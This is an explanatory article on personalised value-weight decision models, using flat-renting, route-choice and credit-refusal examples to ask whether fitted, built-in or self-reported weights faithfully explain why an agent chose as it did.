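# Do learned value weights explain why an agent acted? Interpretability of personalised decision models

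## What is a value-weight model of a decision-maker?

A value-weight model describes how a person, program or other agent chooses between options. It scores each option on features such as price, noise or fairness, multiplies each score by a weight for how much that feature counts, and adds up the results. The model predicts or recommends the option with the highest total. Economists and decision analysts have used such models for decades, and AI developers now use them to adapt software to individual users. A model whose weights describe one person or agent is called a personalised decision model.

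A list such as "cheapness 0.5, quiet 0.3, short commute 0.2" shows at a glance what a tenant supposedly cares about. Whether it also explains why the tenant took one flat and turned down another depends on where the numbers came from and on some arithmetic that the list leaves out.

### The weighted sum

Take a tenant with two flats to choose from. An *attribute* is a feature on which the options differ and to which the model gives a weight: here cheapness, quiet and a short commute. An *attribute score* is the number an option gets on one attribute before any weighting, in this case from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A *value weight* is a number for how much one unit of an attribute counts for or against an option. If xᵢ is the score of option x on attribute i, and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute, the total value or *utility* of the option is

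U(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ

| Attribute | Weight | Score of flat A | Score of flat B | Weight × (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapness | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.20 |
| Quiet | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.21 |
| Short commute | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.02 |
| Total | | 0.56 | 0.59 | +0.03 |

Flat A gets 0.40 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.56. Flat B gets 0.20 + 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.59, so a tenant who follows the rule strictly takes B.

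The attribute here is cheapness, so a higher score is better. A modeller could instead score rent and give it a negative weight. In *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well chatbots discover what a user wants, each user has a preferred direction on an attribute (such as much or little technical jargon) and a separate weight for how much that attribute matters.

The scores need not rise in a straight line either. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A hybrid machine learning framework for analyzing human decision making*, pass each raw measurement through its own curve before weighting it, so that the first hundred euros off the rent can count for more than the next hundred. Whatever the curves, adding up the scores assumes that an attribute counts for the same amount regardless of the other attributes, which decision analysts call preference independence. Suppose the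 tenant would work from home in a quiet flat and go to the office otherwise. The commute then matters less in quiet flats, and a fixed weight on commuting cannot express that. Guo and colleagues add a neural network to the sum to capture such interactions, but nobody can read off what the network has learned.

### Weight and contribution

The last column of the table gives each attribute's *contribution* to this particular choice, which is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two flats on that attribute. Cheapness has by far the largest weight, but it contributed −0.20 to B, the flat the tenant took. Quiet contributed +0.21 in favour of B, and the commute added +0.02. Without quiet, the tenant would have rented A. So "cheapness matters most to this tenant" is an accurate description of the weights, but it doesn't explain why the tenant chose B.

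A criterion's weight can differ even more from its contribution to a decision. *Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models* (Ouerdane, 2026) compares two candidates with grades in seven medical subjects. Anatomy has the highest weight, 8, but contributes nothing because both candidates have 74 in it. Biology and chemistry both have weight 7, but the winning candidate leads by 18 points in biology and trails by 10 in chemistry, so biology contributes +126 and chemistry −70. The winner's total weighted score is only 18 higher.

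*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) calculates each attribute's contribution as weight times difference, and defines the "driver" of a choice as the attribute that most strongly supports the predicted option. Quiet is the driver of the tenant's choice.

A weight also means little without the scale it multiplies. If a cheapness score of 0 stands for a rent of €2,000 a month and a score of 1 for €1,000, flat A at €1,200 scores 0.8 and flat B at €1,600 scores 0.4. If the modeller then stretches the scale so that 0 stands for €3,000, the scores become 0.9 and 0.7, and the difference shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. The weight has to double from 0.5 to 1.0 to predict the same choices. The contribution is still 0.20 and the tenant hasn't changed, but someone who compared the two lists of weights would conclude that the tenant had become much keener on saving money.

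Ouerdane similarly notes that the scores' zero point and unit are arbitrary, so "0.7 on price" has no meaning alone, but differences between options' scores are meaningful. Ratios of weights are meaningful too, provided they keep their units. A full unit of quiet is worth 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 units of cheapness on the first scale, or €600 a month, and the stretched scale also gives €600. Economists call this *willingness to pay*.

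### How weights are learned from choices

A developer has to infer the tenant's weights. The usual method is to show people two options at a time, record which one they choose, and look for weights that fit those choices. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about who should receive a donated kidney, calls such pairwise comparison a popular strategy for eliciting moral preferences for AI.

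Real choosers are not perfectly consistent, and the strict rule "take the higher total" would break at the first slip. Most of the work therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns a difference in utility into a probability:

P(B over A) = σ(U(B) − U(A)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The logistic function σ equals 0.5 when the two options tie and approaches 1 or 0 as the difference between them grows. For the two flats the difference is 0.03, which gives B a probability of about 0.507. Multiplying all three weights by 100 raises the difference to 3 and B's probability to about 0.95. The tenant's priorities are the same in both cases, because the weights keep their proportions, but the tenant acts on them more reliably in the second. In a logistic model the overall size of the weights represents this reliability,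 so a modeller who rescales them to add up to 1 loses that information unless a separate number records it.

Fitting estimates the weights from recorded choices. A program starts with trial weights, calculates how probable they make each choice, and adjusts them until the whole record is as probable as it can be. When the attribute scores are fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression. For example, suppose the tenant chose B, which differs from A by −0.4 on cheapness, +0.7 on quiet and +0.1 on commute. The program changes the weights in proportion to those differences, so the weight on quiet rises a good deal, the weight on commute rises slightly and the weight on cheapness falls. The less probable the choice was under the previous weights, the more the program changes them.

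One choice reveals little about the tenant's weights. A tenant who cared only about quiet would have taken B, and so would one who cared only about the commute. With positive weights, the choice of B favours any mix in which 0.7 times the weight on quiet plus 0.1 times the weight on commute exceeds 0.4 times the weight on cheapness. Further pairs with different trade-offs narrow this down, but there can be too many attributes for the number of questions a person is willing to answer. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that when a computer represents options by thousands of features, any of them could in principle have produced the choice.

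### What makes a model personal

The simplest personalised model is a separate list of weights for each person, fitted only to that person's choices. It needs many choices from each person. A design needs fewer if everyone shares the same attributes and only the weights differ between people.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) argues for fitting weights to each person. If 51% of people prefer one answer from a chatbot and 49% prefer another, a model that always serves the majority disappoints almost half its users every time. The paper's system, built at Google DeepMind, learns a common set of attributes from many people's comparisons. For a new user, it keeps the attributes fixed and fits only the personal weights, by logistic regression. In experiments with simulated users, about 30 comparisons were enough for it to adapt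 well. However, the attributes are unnamed outputs of a neural network, so a reader can't tell what a person values from a weight of 0.5 on output number 17, as they could from the same weight on "cheapness".

Other designs add an individual adjustment to a set of population weights. If tenants in general have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a noise-sensitive tenant might have adjustments of −0.1, +0.2 and −0.1, giving personal weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) applies this to image generators, with weights learned from the pictures each user prefers. A penalty on the individual adjustment keeps users with few recorded choices close to the population weights.

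The split also lets researchers delete the individual part and see whether predictions get worse, which a single list of weights does not allow. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two large collections of people's choices between chatbot answers and found no reliable loss. In one collection, accuracy on new choices changed by 0.0007, which is indistinguishable from zero. The method can find individual differences when they are strong. On artificial users given conflicting tastes, personal weights predicted 91% of new choices, compared with 52% for a single shared set. The real people may still have differed in ways too faint for the method to detect, or in ways its attributes could not express. Even so, a list of weights assigned to one person may contain very little information specific to that person.

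In Li and colleagues' scheme, both the weights and the preferred direction vary with the situation as well as the user. For example, a woman who wants precise medical terms while studying for an exam may want plain language in an emergency.

Researchers have recently fitted such models in different fields. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each person's priorities from 20 choices, which involved moral dilemmas for 450 participants and films for another 449. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used the route choices of 388 Swiss train travellers to sort them into three groups. The large group put nearly all its weight on comfort, while the two smaller ones leaned towards time and cost.

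### Built-in, fitted and reported weights

These lists all look alike, but they can come from three sources, and what a list implies about the agent depends on its source.

*Built-in weights* are the ones an agent's own decision procedure uses to compute a weighted sum when it chooses. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulated drivers who always take the route with the best weighted sum of fuel use, comfort and travel time. These drivers certainly use their weights, because a programmer wrote the rule, but how much of the choice the weights account for is still an open question. Suppose a rental website picks flats by the weighted sum above, but works out its "quiet" score from the average income of the neighbourhood. "It picked B because B is quieter" would then describe the arithmetic correctly but be misleading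 about the flats.

*Fitted weights* are an observer's estimates from a record of choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a logit model, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model, to the choices of language models, and uses its weights to calculate how much the language models would pay for each attribute. With fitted weights, it is uncertain whether the decision-maker computes a weighted sum at all. A tenant might instead rule out every flat with a quiet score below 0.3 and take the cheapest of the rest, without adding anything up. This tenant would reject A and rent B, as the weighted sum predicts. An observer could fit weights to many such choices and predict the next one fairly well, but still be wrong about how the tenant decides.

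*Reported weights* are the weights a person or a model claims to have used. If the tenant says that the commute decided the choice, the report may be a lie or an honest mistake. It may also be correct by luck, if the tenant recites what tenants usually care about and happens to have the same priorities. For people, often the only thing to test a report against is a set of fitted weights, which are also open to doubt.

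In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) studied assigned, fitted and self-reported weights in one experiment. They invented 100 agents, each with random weights on five attributes of some purchase. One agent, Macbeth, buys flats. They used the weights to generate example choices, then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to imitate those choices without showing the models the weights. They then fitted weights to the models' new choices by logistic regression and, in separate conversations, asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

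The random weights are built into the imaginary Macbeth, because a formula used them to produce his choices. They are not known to be built into the language model that imitates him, which may reach similar choices in another way. Plunkett and colleagues therefore compared the reports with the fitted weights. That comparison tests the reports only as well as the fitted weights describe how the model chooses.

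## What makes an explanation faithful and not merely readable?

Two lists of weights can agree and both be wrong about how a choice was made. Suppose the tenant reports that quiet was the deciding factor, and the weights fitted to the tenant's past choices also make quiet the deciding factor. The tenant may still have taken flat B because a friend lives downstairs. Comparing the lists would not reveal this, so researchers need a standard based on what actually produced the choice.

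### Legible, plausible and faithful

A *legible model* has parts that a person can read and follow, whether or not the model matches the agent's internal workings. A *plausible explanation* convinces people. A *faithful explanation* correctly states what produced the agent's choice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on natural language processing, is the usual source for the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations.

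"The tenant took B for the quiet" is easy to read and believe, but it is unfaithful if the friend downstairs was the deciding factor. A complete printout of a neural network's arithmetic is faithful because it includes everything that produced the output, but nobody could follow it.

Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate process produces after the choice. A developer trains a text generator on explanations that people wrote, then attaches it to a predictive model. The generator learns what human explanations sound like, but nothing guarantees that its sentences match the model's calculations. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

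Usefulness is another separate quality, as Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a question-answering system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted words signal a correct answer, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reaches its answers. Better decisions by users are therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful. Users' ratings of explanations are no evidence either, because users could only tell whether an explanation matched the model if they already understood the model.

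Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a developer's claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be tested. Attention weights govern how strongly a network draws on each word of a text. Several studies in 2019 cast doubt on the view, then held by many researchers, that these weights directly show the network's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it will always depart from the real process in some cases, and anyone who looks hard enough will find a counterexample. They would rather ask for which models, tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to use. For example, the tenant's three weights might explain choices between flats at €1,000 to €1,600 a month well, but explain choices above €1,900 badly because the tenant can't pay that much. Jacovi and Goldberg left open the problem of how to measure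 the degree of faithfulness.

### Having a reason and acting on it

The philosopher Donald Davidson made a similar distinction for human action in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Many philosophers at the time held that reasons could not be causes. On their view, giving a reason redescribes an action so that it makes sense. For example, when we learn that a driver raised an arm to signal a turn, we recognise the movement as part of a familiar pattern.

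Davidson replied that this leaves something out. The driver may have had a reason to signal and raised an arm without that reason playing any part in the act. Davidson argued that acting for a reason means that the reason causes the act, in the ordinary sense of cause and effect. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, his essay did most to make this causal view dominant again.

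The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of someone who hoovers early in the morning, knowing that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. This person may recognise both facts as reasons but act on only one of them, and the hoovering would look the same in either case.

Davidson analysed a reason as a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind, together with a belief that this act is of that kind. In a value-weight model, the weight on quiet roughly corresponds to the attitude, and the quiet scores roughly correspond to the belief that B is quieter. Together they give quiet a contribution of +0.21, but that doesn't establish that the tenant chose B because it was quieter. The weight, the scores and the contribution would be the same if the tenant had signed for B because of the friend downstairs.

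In a later essay on weakness of will, Davidson added that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent judges best. A "weight" can therefore mean either how much the tenant thinks quiet should count or how much quiet actually influences the tenant's choice. For example, a tenant may sincerely put saving money first and still keep renting the prettier, more expensive flat.

Davidson's view that reasons are states of mind has drawn objections, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now counts it as a minority view. When Othello kills Desdemona because, as he thinks, she has been unfaithful, he deliberates about her conduct, not his own beliefs. On the opposing view, the tenant's reason would be that B is quiet, and the weight would only measure how much that fact counts with the tenant. But a person can still know a fact that favours an act and do the act for a different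 reason, so having a reason is still different from acting on it.

### Predicting choices in changed cases

The simplest test is to use the explanation to predict choices that were not used to build it. If the explanation is itself a model, such as a list of weights, its *fidelity* is the share of those choices it predicts correctly. If it is in words, researchers can show it to people who have no access to the model and ask them to predict what the model will do.

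The tenant who adds up weighted scores and the one who rules out flats below 0.3 on quiet before looking at price both choose B. Suppose the landlord of flat A cuts the rent by €100 to €1,100, which raises its cheapness score from 0.8 to 0.9. A's total rises to 0.61, above B's 0.59, so the tenant who adds up scores would switch to A. The tenant with the cutoff would still find A too noisy and stay with B. This single case distinguishes the two rules, which even a hundred pairs of flats on which they agree could not do.

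A wrong prediction shows that something is missing from the explanation, but a correct one is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, because different processes can lead to the same choices. A researcher who infers matching reasoning from matching choices is assuming that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption behind many published tests of faithfulness. It fails for the two tenants on any set of flats where their different rules lead to the same choices.

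Correlated attributes cause a similar problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a method that labels the components of a neural network and scores each label by how well it predicts when the component is active. A label can score well even if it names something that usually accompanies what the component responds to, and such a label may fail on new data. Similarly, in a city where the quiet flats are all on upper floors, a weight on quiet would predict the choices of a tenant who cares only about the view.

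### Changing or removing an attribute

A more direct method is to change one attribute, hold everything else fixed and see whether the choice changes. If both flats have the same quiet score, B's lead of 0.03 becomes a deficit of 0.18, so the weights predict that the tenant will now choose A. If the tenant does choose A, the difference in quiet was necessary for the choice of B.

Researchers also run the test in reverse, keeping only the attributes that the explanation names. This version measures *sufficiency*, while the original, which removes those attributes, measures *comprehensiveness*. "B has the shorter commute" passes the sufficiency test because, if the flats differed only in their commutes, B would lead by 0.02 and the tenant would take it. It fails the comprehensiveness test because B would still lead by 0.01 if only the commutes were made equal, so the choice doesn't depend on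 the shorter commute.

There is more than one way to remove an attribute, and the choice can change the decision. One way is to give both flats the same quiet score. The tenant who adds makes the same choice whether that score is 0.9 or 0.2, but the tenant with the cutoff takes A at 0.9 and rejects both flats at 0.2. Another way is to leave the noise level out of the advertisement, but a suspicious tenant might then assume the flats are very noisy.

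Neural networks can react oddly to inputs with pieces blanked out, because their training may not have included such inputs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, therefore set two conditions for a faithful explanation. Its scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of a researcher's changes to the input, and the model must have been trained to handle that kind of change. They train their own language model on text with hidden words, so its training covers inputs with missing words.

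Backup causes can also hide an attribute's influence. Suppose the tenant refuses any flat that is noisy or damp, and A is both. Fixing only the noise or only the damp wouldn't change the refusal, so testing one attribute at a time would suggest that neither matters. Even when changing an attribute does change the decision, the test shows only that the attribute made a difference, not how the tenant used it. Both tenants respond to quiet, but only one weighs it against the rent.

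### Changing the weight itself

If the weights are part of the agent, a researcher can change one and check whether the agent's choices change as the explanation implies. For example, a program that picks flats by the weighted sum should prefer B to A as long as 0.7 times the weight on quiet exceeds 0.18, and switch to A once that weight falls below about 0.257. The researcher can test this by running the program with a weight of 0.25.

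The test requires access to the agent itself. If an observer fits a weight of 0.3 to a human tenant, changing that number won't change how the tenant chooses. The closest equivalent to changing a person's weight is an event such as the birth of a baby, which makes quiet matter more but also changes much else.

In a neural network, researchers must first find the internal state that plays the role of a value weight. Madsen and colleagues stress that even if a classifier can read information from the network's internal states, the network may not use it. Altering the state gives better evidence. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 to name the capital of the US state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

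An experiment of this kind shows that a state affects the output, but the label on the state can still be wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a component labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Turning it up or down has exactly the predicted effect, even though the label is incomplete. The rental website that works out "quiet" from neighbourhood income would also pass this kind of experiment.

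A weight can also cause a choice in the wrong way. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) quotes a case that Davidson raised. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves the climber so much that the rope slips. The want and the belief caused the movement, but the climber never chose to let go. Similarly, a tenant might long for quiet so badly that they panic and sign for the first flat on the list, which happens to be B. The tenant would have chosen differently if the longing had been weaker, so the weight passes the test, even though the tenant never weighed quiet against anything.

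### Tracing a report and a choice to the same cause

Reported weights need a further check because they can be accurate by luck. A *grounded report* is a self-report caused by the same internal state that produces the choice. Suppose an AI agent picks flats for the tenant and says that quiet counted most. A researcher weakens the internal state that acts as the weight on quiet, and the agent switches to flat A. If it now also reports caring less about quiet, the report and the choice depend on the same state. If it still names quiet as its chief concern, the report has some other source, such as what people usually write about renting flats. Researchers have begun to run such experiments on language models.

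The result depends on which state the researcher changes. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, the name "Macbeth" might trigger both a habit of choosing and a separately memorised description of Macbeth's tastes. Changing the representation of the name would then alter both, even if the description had no connection to the weights. The researcher therefore has to change the state used to weigh the options.

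A report with the right cause can still have the wrong content. It might rise and fall with the true weight but always be double its size. Šekrst and Geld make a related objection to natural language autoencoders, in which one copy of a language model describes an internal state in English and another copy tries to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which only requires the description to identify the state, much as "the flat opposite the bakery" identifies flat B without giving any reason for choosing it.

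### When criteria of faithfulness conflict

Researchers who agree to test explanations by changing inputs can still reach opposite verdicts on the same explanation. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare eight published criteria. All eight apply to explanations that score or select the features behind a single output, and none involves changing the model. The criteria fall into three families.

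| Family | What should happen if the explanation is faithful | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The scores predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity; faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the named features moves the output | Comprehensiveness; area over the perturbation curve; prediction gap on important features |
| Retained support and invariance | The named features alone keep the output high, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency; insertion curve; prediction gap on unimportant features |

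Shanklin and colleagues construct a small model to prove that the criteria can conflict. It has four features and outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three explanations that score the features differently. Infidelity measures the scores against those four drops, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features with the highest scores.

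| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one criterion. The top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but when only features 1 and 2 are left, the output falls from 20 to 1, because those two contribute little without the others. Removing features 3 and 4 together also reduces the output to 1, although removing either alone lowers it by at most 2.

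Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict when attributes interact. In a plain weighted sum, keeping an attribute adds as much to the score as removing it takes away, so the two criteria always rank explanations of the same length in the same order. That agreement is no longer guaranteed if, for example, a tenant cares less about the commute when the flat is quiet.

Shanklin and colleagues don't think there is one correct criterion of faithfulness that the others measure poorly. An explanation that lists "features 1 and 2" can mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and readers can't tell which from the list alone. They advise deciding what people will use the explanation to claim, choosing comparisons and scoring to fit, and publishing that choice with its justification. The justification can draw on the question the explanation answers, the rules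 that govern it, and its purpose.

Shanklin and colleagues try this on a procedure from the US bank Wells Fargo for telling people why it refused them credit. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and names the factors that account for most of the difference. Since a refused applicant wants to know what approval would have taken, they favour a reference profile close to the approval line. The bank's illustration used a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

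Interactions between factors are harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's method, a relative of the SHAP attribution scores, splits the 4 into 2 and 2. A notice limited to two reasons would then list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the combination would lower the score by the full 4, and the notice would not prompt an applicant whose credit use was misreported to check it. Shanklin and colleagues offer no replacement rule, because ranking factors by their separate effects fails when either of two problems is enough for the penalty. Their advice also lets a lender pick whichever criterion its notices already pass, unless someone outside the company can challenge the justification.

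### Legal duties to give the actual reasons

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues report that this duty is still in force, although in 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on applying it to complex algorithms. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can comply without giving any weights.

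In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to the judgment as quoted by datenschutz notizen. Mondaq adds that a complex formula is not enough, and that the company must also explain any mismatch between the actual profile and the one it disclosed. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a test by changed cases. Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds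 a right to an explanation of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the main duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 itself was not postponed, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk were, so it is unclear whether a refused borrower can rely on the article before then.

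## If the weights are built into the agent, do they explain what it does?

A company could most easily give the actual reasons for a decision if its program decided by adding up weighted scores. The weights would then help cause the decision, and an engineer could test each one's effect by changing it and running the program again.

Suppose a self-driving car has to choose between two routes, and its program scores each one for speed and safety. The speed weight is 0.6 and the safety weight is 0.4.

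| | Speed | Safety | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 8 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Safe route | 5 | 7 | 5.8 |
| Contribution in favour of the fast route | +1.8 | −1.6 | +0.2 |

The car takes the fast route because that route's speed advantage, weighted at 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, is larger than its safety disadvantage, weighted at 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. We can also use the weights to work out when the car would choose differently. If the speed weight is w and the safety weight is 1 − w, the fast route totals 3 + 5w and the safe route 7 − 2w. These are equal when w is 4/7, or about 0.57. If the scores stay the same, lowering the speed weight to 0.5 should make the car switch to the safe route.

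If the car does switch, the weights have passed the most direct test. The explanation "It took the fast route because the gain in speed outweighed the loss in safety" is then faithful to the final step in the calculation, but it doesn't explain where the 8 and the 3 came from.

### Splitting expected reward by type

A route's score has to sum up what will happen on the whole journey. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns to estimate such sums by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action. Its rule for what to do in each situation is called a *policy*, and it gradually learns one that earns as much reward as possible over time. The *Q-value* of an action, written Q(s, a), is the program's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and then following its policy.

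*Multi-objective reinforcement learning* uses a separate reward for each aim, such as speed or safety. The program can then estimate a separate Q-value for each type of reward c and combine them with weights:

Q(s, a) = Σ w_c Q_c(s, a)

Researchers call this *reward decomposition*. The scores of 8 and 3 in the table are Q_c values for the fast route. Some papers build the weights into the rewards beforehand, so they write the formula as a plain sum. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), researchers first split up rewards to make learning faster, and only later used the parts to explain an agent's choices.

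Without the decomposition, the program stores only the totals, 6.0 and 5.8. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues point out in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI* that such an agent can explain a decision only by reporting that the chosen action had a higher expected reward than the others. An agent with separate Q-values can show the reward it expected for each objective and how the user's preferences combined these into a choice. Mannion and colleagues see this as a large advantage, and they are right about the final step of the calculation.

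*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to present the parts. A *reward difference explanation* lists the difference between two actions on each type of reward, here +1.8 for speed and −1.6 for safety. A *minimal sufficient explanation* shortens the list to the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If the fast route also had a slightly smoother surface, worth +0.1, the minimal explanation would omit it because the 1.8 advantage in speed already outweighs the 1.6 disadvantage in safety.

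Splitting the reward need not make the agent worse. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared learning with and without the split in a simulated driving task and found similar results.

A planning program can offer an even clearer explanation, because it calculates its policy from a model of the world that a designer wrote. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, a robot crossing a building weighs travel time against collisions and intrusiveness, meaning how much it disturbs people by driving through private areas. The system explains the robot's route by comparing it with good alternatives. For example, one alternative would have been five minutes shorter, but the expected number of collisions would have been 0.4 higher, making it worse overall under the robot's weights.

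The designer has to supply a formula for each attribute, so the explanation can give minutes and collisions instead of abstract scores. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the system gives counts, such as five places where the robot is not intrusive and two where it is somewhat intrusive. A user can check these figures against a map of the building, which would be impossible with a score like "intrusiveness 3.2".

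### What a score called "safety" measures

In reinforcement learning, a neural network usually estimates the Q-values. *Integrating Policy Summaries* describes a network that has a separate output for each type of reward, with many lower layers shared between the outputs. An engineer can read the weight on the safety output but can't easily follow how the network calculated that output's value.

The "safety" output is named after the reward that trained it. Suppose engineers penalised the car for driving on roads with many recorded accidents, but the police record few accidents on remote roads. The network may then give an unlit mountain road a high safety score. The label would mislead passengers, as "quiet" did on the rental website.

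Researchers who study value learning face this problem directly because they learn the scores as well as the weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* separates the two tasks. The first, *value grounding*, is to learn how to score options on each value from comparisons in which someone has judged how much better one option is than another on that value alone. The second, *value system identification*, is to keep those scores fixed and look for the weights that reproduce one agent's behaviour. Using the same scores for every agent makes their weights comparable.

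The paper tests the method on simulated agents with known weights. In one simulation, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). The program learned its scores from 10,000 pairs of action sequences. For every set of weights tested, these scores correctly predicted more than 98% of preferences between new sequences. The program then recovered the agents' weights to within 0.002, and the complete model predicted over 99% of their preferences.

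The other simulation used 714 road segments from Shanghai. The learned scores gave the right preference every time, and the complete model was right in at least 95% of cases. Some of the recovered weights were wrong because roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so different weights can produce the same routes.

These percentages measure how well the program learned the definitions it was given, but the definitions can be surprising. In the Shanghai simulation, a road segment counts as less "comfortable" the faster its traffic moves, so a driver with all the weight on comfort avoids fast roads. Someone who read "comfort 0.67" in a list of weights would probably not guess that comfort meant slower traffic.

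Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues faced a harder version of the problem when they studied real Swiss train travellers. Each traveller made nine choices between two routes that differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. When a route was better on only one of the two, which happened in 28% of cases, they did not constrain which route the network rated as more comfortable.

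When the researchers fitted a single set of weights to everyone, the weights matched 80.7% of the choices, but comfort received 0.99 and time and cost received zero. Taken literally, these weights mean that Swiss travellers don't care how long a journey takes or what it costs. The researchers suspect the result comes from the 28% of cases in which the network could give any answer. Since the network also had the travel times and prices, it could have given a higher "comfort" score to a route that was only cheaper or faster.

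The comfort scores nevertheless passed the researchers' check, agreeing with the definition of comfort in every case where the definition gave an answer. The check could not detect misleading scores in the other cases.

Even a complete set of comparisons would not fully determine the routes' scores, because a comparison shows which route is better on a value but not by how much. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove this with a small example, adapted here to three routes. Route 1 scores 1 on comfort and 0 on cost, route 2 scores 0 and 1, and route 3 is in between on both. The routes rank the same on each value whether route 3 scores 0.3 on both or 0.3 on comfort and 0.7 on cost. Suppose a traveller likes route 1 best and route 3 least. If route 3 scores 0.3 on both values, weights of 0.6 for comfort and 0.4 for cost give that order, with totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If it scores 0.7 on cost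 instead, no positive weights give that order.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore adjust the scores and weights together. When they learned the scores first and fitted the weights afterwards, the match with the travellers' choices fell from 80.7% to 75.0%. The joint method predicts better, but it makes the meaning of "comfort" depend partly on the choices the model is meant to explain.

In another run, the researchers relaxed the requirement that scores follow the definitions. The match rose to 89.5%, and the weights changed to 0.15 for time, 0.35 for cost and 0.50 for comfort. However, the "time" score now agreed with the actual travel times in only 64% of comparisons. A reader who judged by how sensible the weights looked would prefer this list to the one that gives everything to comfort, even though its labels are less accurate.

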